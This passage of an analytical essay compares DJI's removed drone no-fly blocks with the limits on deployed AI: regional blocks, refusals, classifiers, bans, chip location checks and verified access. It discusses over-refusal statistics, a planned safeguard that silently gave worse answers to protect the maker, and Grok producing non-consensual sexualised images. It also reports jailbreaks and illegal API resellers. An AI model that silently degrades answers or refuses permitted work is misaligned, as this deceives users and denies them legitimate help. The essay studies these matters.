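The lawyers' statement suggests a motive that DJI did not mention. People who depend on a safety feature may blame its maker when it fails. SkySafe, a drone detection company, suggested that liability and the difficulty of keeping a worldwide map up to date were the simplest explanations for DJI's decision. It said DJI was no longer "legally on the hook" for enforcing airspace restrictions. That assumes DJI had been liable before, which is doubtful because the company had always told pilots that they were responsible. DJI could still have feared lawsuits it expected to win. The crash can't have prompted the decision, however, because DJI had already removed the blocks in much of Europe.

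Competition may also have influenced DJI's decision. Smulders said that Autel and Skydio had no comparable restrictions, so a pilot tired of asking for unlocks could buy a different drone. Welsh made a similar point, saying that if a brand of car refused to drive to places where its owner had permission to go, people would switch brands or complain loudly. He denied that saving money on staff had been a focus, though DJI no longer needs people to review unlocks.

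Some people suspected that DJI was retaliating against the United States, where it faced a possible ban over security concerns. DJI denied this and said it had planned to make the American change months earlier but delayed it to make sure the update worked. The European dates support DJI's account, since a company retaliating against Washington would have had no reason to start in Belgium and Cyprus a year earlier. They don't rule out some political influence on the American date.

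### What governments rely on instead

DJI told Hunterbrook that Remote ID gives the authorities "the tools they need to enforce existing rules". That is an advantage over 2013, when an officer might have had no information beyond the sight of the drone.

Remote ID has several gaps. Many drones under 250 grams are exempt, and Engadget reported that owners could switch the signal off on DJI's lightest models. The geofence had covered those models, so DJI removed their block without any certainty that Remote ID would replace it. Adams expected that many owners of older drones would not comply. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* that DJI warned in October 2026 of a pirated copy of its flight app that can turn Remote ID off. Remote ID also works only where someone is receiving the signal. Smulders said that Dedrone's network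 could protect just over half of Americans, though that is a seller's figure.

Akemann's drone was one of the light models, and DJI did not know whether it had been broadcasting. Investigators traced it through a piece lodged in the plane's wing, according to LAist's *Drone operator to plead guilty in crash that damaged water-dropping plane* (2025), so a near miss would have left them without that evidence. DJI then gave the FBI the buyer's email address and shipping details.

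LAANC and pilot tests work before a drone takes off, but only for people who use them, because a drone will usually start whether or not its owner has taken the test or asked for permission. LAANC makes it easy to get permission, which removes one excuse for flying without it. The FAA lists passing a safety test among a drone pilot's duties, and a pilot who has studied for one should at least know that restricted airspace exists.

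For everyone else, the government relies on punishment, and the FAA has become stricter. An executive order of June 2025 called for full enforcement of the law against dangerous drone flights. According to an FAA policy in the Federal Register, the agency told its staff on 21 January 2026 that they must take legal action whenever a drone flight endangers the public, violates an airspace restriction or furthers another crime. Flying's *Drone Pilots Face Harsher FAA Enforcement Under New Guidance* describes this as a shift from "compliance first to enforcement first". Previously, the agency had mainly tried to get pilots to follow the rules without imposing penalties.

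The FAA can fine drone operators up to $75,000 per violation and suspend or revoke a pilot's licence. But the fines announced in FAA (2026) ranged from $1,771 to $36,770, for 18 operations from 2023 to 2025. The FAA also acted against eight pilots' licences. One fine, of $20,371, was for a flight near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home, on 13 January 2025, the day DJI's American change took effect. The FAA did not name the drone's maker, so the date may be a coincidence.

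The largest fine was for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire in April 2023. The announcement indicates that the FAA imposed it in 2025, which would be at least 20 months after the flight. In April 2026 the agency introduced a faster process, called DETER, for certain minor violations. Autonomy Global's *FAA's New DETER Program* compares it to a plea agreement because the pilot admits liability and gives up some legal rights in return for a lower penalty.

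Speed should help, but 18 fines are very few in a country with more than a million registered drones. Suppose, as an invented example, that one illegal flight in a thousand led to a $20,000 fine. The average cost of an illegal flight would be

$20,000 ÷ 1,000 = $20

A cautious pilot might still stay on the ground for fear of being the one who gets caught. But even a large and certain fine cannot deter someone who does not know that the flight is illegal. During the 2026 World Cup, a 26-year-old man tried to film a church in Houston with a drone, and he now faces charges for flying too close to a World Cup event, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). The report does not make clear whether he knew about the restriction. If he did not, a working geofence could have spared him the charges.

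The authorities had seized more than 500 drones by early July, less than a month into that tournament. In November 2026 the Department of Transportation set up a process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy technology that can detect, track, disable or take over unauthorised drones (Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026)). The process is also meant to limit the danger these tools pose to civil aviation. Adams had likewise warned that bringing down a drone can put other aircraft, radio signals and people on the ground at risk. When the drone would not start, his team only had to send an officer to talk to its pilot.

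## Which limits on deployed AI are enforced in software?

Unlike DJI's geofence, most software limits on AI run on the provider's own servers, so the provider can change them for every customer at once. Location checks on AI chips are more like the geofence, because the chips are in other companies' data centres.

| Limit | Where the check runs | What it relies on | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
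| Regional block | The provider's servers | Apparent location, phone number, payment method | The provider, sometimes on a government's orders |
| Trained refusal | Inside the model | The conversation | The provider, by retraining the model or changing its standing instructions |
| Safety classifier | The provider's servers | The conversation, and sometimes the model's internal activity | The provider |
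| Account ban | The provider's servers | Flagged conversations and sign-up details | The provider, including on appeal |
| Chip location check | The computer that houses the chip, and a distant server | The time a message takes to travel | The chipmaker, if the owner installs the software |
| Term of use or licence | Nowhere | Someone noticing a breach | The company that wrote it |

### Countries, owners and nationalities

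OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where developers may use its API, which lets their own programs send requests to OpenAI's models. China, Russia and Iran are not on the list. Ukraine is on it "with certain exceptions", so the boundary does not always follow a national border. OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded places, so a customer has to notice that a country is missing.

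According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024, a month after a spokesperson said it would crack down on use in unsupported countries. The rule against such use already existed, and OpenAI gave no specific reason for the block.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires Claude.ai users to be physically in a supported place and to have a phone number from one, according to its *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. OpenAI also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country. These checks can wrongly lock out a customer who opened an account at home and is now travelling, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the error can persist after the customer returns.

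Ownership is harder to check than location. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional rule to companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives the main test as ownership of more than 50%, direct or indirect. Anthropic said that companies from restricted regions had kept getting access despite the earlier rule. It argued that the law in places like China can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also worried that they would use its models to build competing ones. The Decoder named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries the rule affects.

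Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the company checks ownership. An ordinary request to a model does not show who holds the customer's shares, so someone has to look at company records or ask. Software can then enforce the decision by closing the account.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Enforcing that limit required knowing each user's nationality, and *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to check it. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, as *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported on the night of the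 order.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The order had followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The classifier checks the content of requests, which the provider already has, whereas the order had required the provider to know each user's nationality.

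The episode may still lead companies to collect more information about their users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

### X's geoblock on Grok images

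A regional limit can also apply to one feature instead of a whole service. In early January 2026 the social network X faced an outcry over Grok, its built-in chatbot. Users had been asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok had posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act.

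X announced new restrictions on 14 January. Worldwide, Grok's account on X would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In places where it was illegal to generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes, X would also block users from doing so. This geoblock covered Grok's account and the Grok tool inside X. X did not name the places in the announcement or explain how it would determine a user's location.

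Location is a poor guide to whether an image of this kind is illegal, because in many countries that depends on whether the person shown consented, how old they are and how explicit the image is. X could have blocked all such images in a country, including those of consenting adults, or tried to assess each one, which no location check can do. DJI had the same difficulty with pilots who had permission to fly.

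After the announcement, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asking for sexualised versions. They often told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) late in the month. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was producing far fewer such images than before.

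X's measures therefore seem to have reduced the public display of these images much more than Grok's ability to make them. The totals combine results from reporters in two countries with different laws, so they don't measure how often the geoblock failed. A better test would have sent identical requests through the same part of X from two countries, one where the images were illegal and one where they were legal. On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation of Grok under the EU's Digital Services Act.

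### Trained refusals

Unlike regional blocks, which depend on facts about the user, refusals and classifiers depend mainly on the conversation. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on both. Its September *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to anyone and has stricter classifiers for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is for customers Anthropic has vetted. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the system card for a newer version.

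Anthropic measured the trained refusals with its additional production safeguards switched off. It gave the model single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Some requests were clearly harmful, while others were about sensitive subjects but fine to answer.

| Setting | Harmful requests with a harmless response | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| API, with no added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
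| Claude.ai, with Anthropic's standing instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

On Claude.ai, Anthropic puts a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's messages. With these instructions, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, but the model refused about 0.34% of harmless requests. Anthropic can edit the instructions without retraining the model. Developers who use the API write their own, so two products built on the same model can have different limits.

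The model did worst on illegal drugs, where it often declined the explicit request and then gave practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic graded strictly, counting many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use. But these tests used single requests, and Anthropic's reviewers found that in longer conversations the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

A small rate of over-refusal can still affect more people than the harmful requests do. Suppose that a million people ask Claude.ai about sensitive subjects, and that one request in a thousand is harmful. At the rates in the table:

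1,000 harmful requests × 99.53% ≈ 995 handled safely

999,000 harmless requests × 0.34% ≈ 3,397 refused

The model would refuse more than three harmless requests for each harmful one it handled safely. That ratio depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is invented, but most people who ask about poisons or explosives are curious, worried or doing their jobs.

### Safety classifiers

Running a large classifier on every conversation would take a lot of computing power, so Anthropic checks for cyber misuse in two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity as it works, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide which to block. The probe can be set to flag conversations readily because a false alarm at that stage uses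 some computing time but does not interrupt the user.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Some of those exchanges may have been harmful, so the system would have wrongly blocked at most 0.05% of the traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a single technique that drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

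Outside testers also had little success against Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which could serve attack or defence. The attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, most products pass it to a less capable Claude model. Users therefore often get a weaker answer, whereas a DJI pilot in a Restricted Zone would have been unable to fly. But the blocks have been broad. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5 soon after its launch, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. In another test, the model refused about 35% of long tasks drawn from many fields.

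Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could have the model weeks or months earlier, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A request to interpret a blood test could trigger the classifier that sends biology requests to a weaker model. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Customers did not have to install an update. Fable still hands over questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

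Refusal rates for harmless requests depend heavily on which requests are tested. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen 100 biological sequences that stood in for toxins and 100 benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the benign sequences. In Anthropic's own test on the API, Sonnet 5 refused only 0.59% of harmless requests. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's test covered many subjects with its extra safeguards off, while *BioFirewall* concentrated on one subject where caution is high. Screening sequences for toxins is itself safety work, so even the refusals of toxin stand-ins may have obstructed something useful.

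### Monitoring and account bans

A provider can also let a conversation proceed, examine it afterwards and act against the account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude's answer covers the type of harm, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should look, and it serves as a signal for reviewers.

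On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flags 1% of the rest. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, too many to justify automatic bans but manageable if reviewers start with the most urgent. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't reflect misuse that both systems miss. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

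Some simpler checks use a stored list, much like DJI's list of zones. Anthropic, for example, compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. This matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. A classifier for images not on the list produced another 2,018.

Anthropic says it can ban an account for repeated breaches of its usage policy, other breaches of its terms, or signing up from an unsupported location. It also sends warnings. For API customers, these depend on the volume of violations across the whole account, so a company that builds an app on Claude can be warned over what its own customers type.

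Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). Anthropic does not divide the total by reason, so it is unknown how many accounts were banned because the user was in an unsupported country.

Appeals give some idea of the mistakes:

January–June 2025: 1,000 overturned ÷ 35,000 appeals ≈ 2.9%

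January–June 2026: 42,000 overturned ÷ 398,000 appeals ≈ 10.6%

The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Neither figure is an error rate for all bans, because in 2026 there was about one appeal for every 29 bans, and people who appeal are probably more likely than others to have a good case. Many of the other banned accounts may have been bulk accounts whose creators opened new ones, but some surely belonged to ordinary users who gave up. Anthropic's own staff review the appeals.

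### Location checks on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but some have got there anyway. Exporters may not know where a chip is a year after they ship it. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported advanced chips have some means of verifying their location. Exporters would also have had to tell the department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. A House version had sponsors from both parties. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

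A data centre is indoors, where satellite positioning works badly, so the usual proposal relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

10 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

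A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China. If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, which includes much of China, but it could also be in Singapore on a slow network. Because only a quick reply can establish that a chip is near the server, the method needs servers close to where chips are supposed to be and someone to investigate the slow replies.

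In December 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced optional software that data-centre operators can install to track the condition and location of their chips. The software sends data to a service that Nvidia runs and, according to Reuters, estimates location partly from communication delays. Nvidia said the software could only read data and could not change a chip's settings or shut it down. An operator might install it to prove compliance or find missing equipment, but a smuggler would have no reason to do so.

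Nvidia has objected strongly to compulsory controls in its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and back doors would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encryption with built-in government access, which researchers found to have serious flaws. Nvidia also had sales in China to protect. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

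Reber's argument is strong against a switch that can disable a chip remotely, since anyone who stole access to it could shut down hospitals' or banks' computers. It is weaker against a signed reply to a timing message, which cannot stop the chip from working. The bill as introduced required location verification but not a kill switch. However, it also called for a study of further security mechanisms, and Nvidia could reasonably fear that required location verification would lead to a required kill switch.

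### Rules that exist only in terms and licences

Companies write many more rules than they enforce in software. Anthropic binds consumers to its usage policy and list of supported regions through its terms of service, and businesses through its commercial terms. If no software checks a rule, a breach has consequences only when the company finds out. It can then close the account or sue.

A developer can start enforcing a contractual rule in software. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026 the *System Card* for Fable 5 announced safeguards that would make the model less effective at certain tasks in building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic argued that a ban written only into the contract restrained only the companies that respected it.

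Unlike the biology and cyber blocks, these safeguards would be invisible to the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently gave worse answers to protect its maker's goals, and later noted that Anthropic had reversed the policy after an outcry from researchers. The objection is serious because users who see a refusal can appeal, rephrase an innocent question or go elsewhere, but they may build on a worse answer if they don't know they got one.

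For an open-weight model, a rule about place or purpose may exist only in the licence. Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. Under its terms, people living in the European Union and companies based there get no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, though they may use products that others have built with them. The model files do not check where they are running, so someone in Berlin who runs them without a licence breaches Meta's terms, but the model works as it would in Boston.

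## What does the drone experience suggest for AI limits?

DJI's history suggests five lessons for companies that limit how their AI is used. Evidence from AI supports some of these lessons much better than others. A lot of that evidence comes from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

### Warnings, hurdles and blocks

In Tampa, sensors detected almost no drones where DJI blocked flight and a great many where it only warned pilots. A block, or even a small hurdle, may therefore deter ordinary users who would ignore a notice. An AI provider could test this by warning some users before answering a restricted request and refusing the same request from others. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though researchers have tested other kinds of warning about AI, with mixed results.

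*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,800 people who had been in a dispute with someone. Each person exchanged eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some people saw no label above the chat, some saw a notice that the chatbot was not human, and the rest saw a warning that it was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter. Some of the warnings also described the harm this can do. The warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they wanted to make peace.

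In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short, general warning did give people some protection when they then talked to a model that was trying to change their beliefs. The two experiments differed in subject and wording, so it is hard to say why only one of the warnings worked.

Both warnings told people that the chatbot might mislead them, which gave them a reason to be careful. Someone who wants a forbidden answer has less reason to heed a notice. The closest evidence on such people comes from a dark-web search engine, not from AI. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) covers about 20 million searches, of which just over three million triggered a warning about child sexual abuse material. It found no detectable change in the rate of such searches after the search engine redesigned its warnings, though more people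 clicked through to sources of help. The study compared new warnings with old ones, so it does not show that removing warnings altogether would have made no difference.

The evidence on what people do after a refusal is better. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large collections of chatbot conversations to study 15 models. The same model sometimes refused a request and sometimes answered a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare what users did next. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to carry on. The others showed no clear effect, and on one of them persistent users retried the refused request.

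So refusals do deter some people, but a user who leaves may ask a different chatbot. Kireyev's method also depends on the models being inconsistent, which gave users some reason to hope for a better answer if they asked again. A drone in a Restricted Zone would not start no matter how many times the pilot tried, so the refusals were probably a weaker deterrent than DJI's block. A more consistent safeguard might deter more people.

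The first lesson is therefore plausible but untested for AI. Providers have the data to test it. For example, Anthropic already warns some accounts that break its rules, and it could publish how many of those accounts stop.

### The cost of drawing limits too wide

DJI blocked some flights that the FAA had permitted, so authorised pilots lost time. AI companies also block lawful work, sometimes on purpose. Analysing malware is an ordinary part of defending a computer network, but in October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that safety classifiers might interrupt this work on the company's publicly available models. Anthropic let security professionals apply for looser limits.

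The measured rates of over-refusal come mostly from test questions, such as the Vals AI test in which Claude Fable 5 refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity. They do not measure how often a working security analyst or nurse is refused. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) points out that studies of refusals have paid little attention to how often users encounter them. Refusals are also hard for outsiders to count. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that the open-source tools for detecting them perform significantly worse than proprietary ones.

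A low average can hide a high rate in one profession. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's model refused 0.34% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of such requests came from security professionals and that every mistaken refusal fell on them. Their refusal rate would be

0.34% ÷ 1% = 34%

The true distribution is surely less lopsided, but a provider can only find out by measuring each group separately.

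For health, the closest evidence comes from interviews in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026). People who had turned to chatbots for mental health support described being refused because their intentions were mistaken for something risky. They felt frustrated, insulted and watched. One person used ChatGPT partly as a spiritual guide and found that it began steering conversations away from religious practices that mattered to their well-being. This person wanted the chatbot to "ask what somebody means" before refusing.

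The researchers also interviewed mental health professionals. One of them contrasted clinical practice with a model's refusal to tell a user where to find methamphetamine. Few people would want a chatbot to answer that question, but a clinician would want to know why the person had asked. The interviews don't measure how often such refusals happen, and people with a bad experience may have been keener to discuss them. But they do show that someone who feels judged by a chatbot may stop asking for help, a harm that a percentage would miss.

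The second lesson therefore also applies to AI, though nobody outside the companies can say how large the burden is. It is harder to act on with AI than with drones. DJI could replace its map with the FAA's, but for most subjects no authority publishes a list of the questions a chatbot may answer, so a provider that wants to stop blocking lawful requests has to decide for itself which requests are lawful.

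### Verified access for security work

DJI's reviewers aimed to answer requests within an hour, but a surveyor could still lose the job while waiting. AI companies that block lawful work also need a fast and fair way to grant exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI now run verified access schemes for cybersecurity. Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI's, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of a product called Daybreak.

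| Scheme and tier | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, and a description of their security work | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | The same, plus evidence of experience in authorised attack testing | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a need that the lower tiers do not meet | None |
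| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Identity or details of the organisation, and sometimes its planned work | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Companies | Similar details, for more advanced testing | None given |

The proof required can be extensive. Anthropic asks individuals for a passport or another physical photo ID, and may ask for a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it follows certain security practices. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

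OpenAI's identity check for individuals includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI will not accept a passkey saved on a phone or computer because it wants one that nobody can copy.

Waiting times have changed with demand. In July 2026 Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. By October, when it introduced the three tiers, the target was seven. It later returned to two days for Defense Access and set two weeks for Red Team Access, but warned that high demand was slowing those reviews. DJI's staff had also struggled with a growing backlog of applications.

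Anthropic's two-day target is 48 times DJI's one-hour target, but the comparison is unfair to Anthropic because DJI's reviewers unlocked one area for a limited time, while Anthropic's approval covers all later work within the tier. The Qualified Entities Program, DJI's standing exemption for public agencies, is a closer match, and its expected approval time in the United States was 24 to 74 hours. Anthropic's approval can also come much sooner than the target. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved the same afternoon, though this is one person's experience from the scheme's first weeks.

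The delay matters most to people who did not expect to need an exemption. A hospital under attack at night may find that the model will not analyse the malware until Anthropic approves the hospital's application. Fire crews had a similar problem with drones when they went to help in another area.

Fairness is harder to achieve than speed. Both companies limit their more powerful tiers to organisations, much as DJI favoured applicants with headed paper. An independent researcher with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on some of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless the user has Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. There is a reason to prefer organisations, since they are easier to check and have more to lose from a scandal, but the preference shuts out skilled people who work alone.

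Anthropic also considers the legal environment where an applicant operates and whether a government could compel access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because it worries that those customers might pass the capability on or put it to another use. DJI did nearly the opposite, giving police forces its broadest exemption.

Rejected applicants have limited recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. At OpenAI, support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

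Approved users still run into blocks. In a September email to a customer, Anthropic (2026) explains how approved users can report a suspected false positive for staff to review. Administrative mistakes can also cause problems, as they did for police drone crews who switched accounts. OpenAI's looser limits are off by default, so an approved analyst who forgets to turn them on gets the standard refusals. If an organisation using Anthropic's API exceeds the user limit for either of the higher tiers, it loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

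The third lesson transfers well, because the companies have run into the same problem and adopted much the same solution. It is less clear whether their version works, because outsiders would need figures on actual waiting times and rejections, not just a target, to judge it. The schemes also collect identity documents, and the DJI server exposed in 2017 held scans of such documents.

### The market in resold access

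Within four years of DJI's first no-fly zones, pilots could buy a way around them. A similar market now exists for AI models. On 24 November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) to warn of a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes them saying that attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission.

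The officials did not say how much of the rise was due to resellers. Attackers who download an open-weight model do not need a reseller, and Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the safeguards on older open-weight models were easy to overcome. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the weaknesses under attack were not new and the hacking tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The warning is therefore good evidence that criminals use resold access, but not that closing the resellers would stop the attacks.

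Many buyers are not criminals. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for unofficial services in the code behind academic papers. They started with 92 projects that used commercial language models, all from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 (about 23%) relied on at least one such service. They then searched other code and identified 17 services that researchers had used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues do not treat this as misconduct in itself, since researchers may face high prices and have no official way to buy access.

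Buyers could not be sure what they were getting. The team tested 24 model offerings from three of the services with a method that identifies a model by its answers, and 11 (45.83%) failed. On a set of medical exam questions, one Google model scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the unofficial ones. Some sellers were probably substituting a different model, though a technical fault could also make answers worse. Drone owners had similar doubts about Coptersafe's products in 2017. Fifteen of the 17 services did not say clearly who ran them, and four had closed by the time the paper came out.

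*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who openly advertise access to Claude and ChatGPT and take payment in yuan. It reports that about six of them share one office building. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* had reported the same figure in October, out of roughly 30 tenants, and attributed it to a single occupant of the building. The two articles are therefore not independent evidence of the market's size.

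The limits are not the only reason people buy resold access. Some resellers charge less than the official price, so they would attract customers even if the providers sold to every country. Better exemptions would also help less here than they would have with drones. A surveyor with FAA approval could unlock a zone through an official, if slow, process, but a student in Beijing cannot get ordinary access to Claude by proving who they are. Anthropic could shrink the resale market in unsupported regions only by changing the regional rule or by finding and closing the accounts that supply it.

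### Limits that companies loosen

DJI introduced its blocks voluntarily and later removed them without any regulator asking it to. An AI company can also loosen a limit it set for itself. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, and in April it added tiers for people willing to prove they defended computer systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company presented the change as support for defenders. The change included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests.

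According to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*, OpenAI argued that risk depends on what a model can do, who is using it, how they are using it and how much access they have. That is a sensible reason to treat a hospital's security team differently from an anonymous account, provided that the identity checks work.

The change loosened the limit only for people who passed those checks. The researcher at AppSec Santa described it as a tightening, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.4-Cyber from everyone else. OpenAI's change is more like DJI's decision in 2015 to let verified pilots unlock some zones than its decision a decade later to stop blocking flights. Anthropic's revision of Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 went further, because it applied to ordinary users. Anthropic said it revised the classifier because the original version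 had blocked too many harmless questions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic kept their limits on dangerous requests.

These cases show that a provider can change a limit when it weighs the drawbacks differently, as DJI did. It can also reverse the change. Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. The cases do not show that AI companies are about to drop their safeguards.

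Outsiders therefore need a way to notice when a limit changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tracks refusals over time, which can reveal a shift even if the provider doesn't announce it. Drone researchers have not yet published a good before-and-after comparison for DJI's blocks, but anyone with access to an AI model can start collecting baseline figures now.

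### The objection that DJI is a single case

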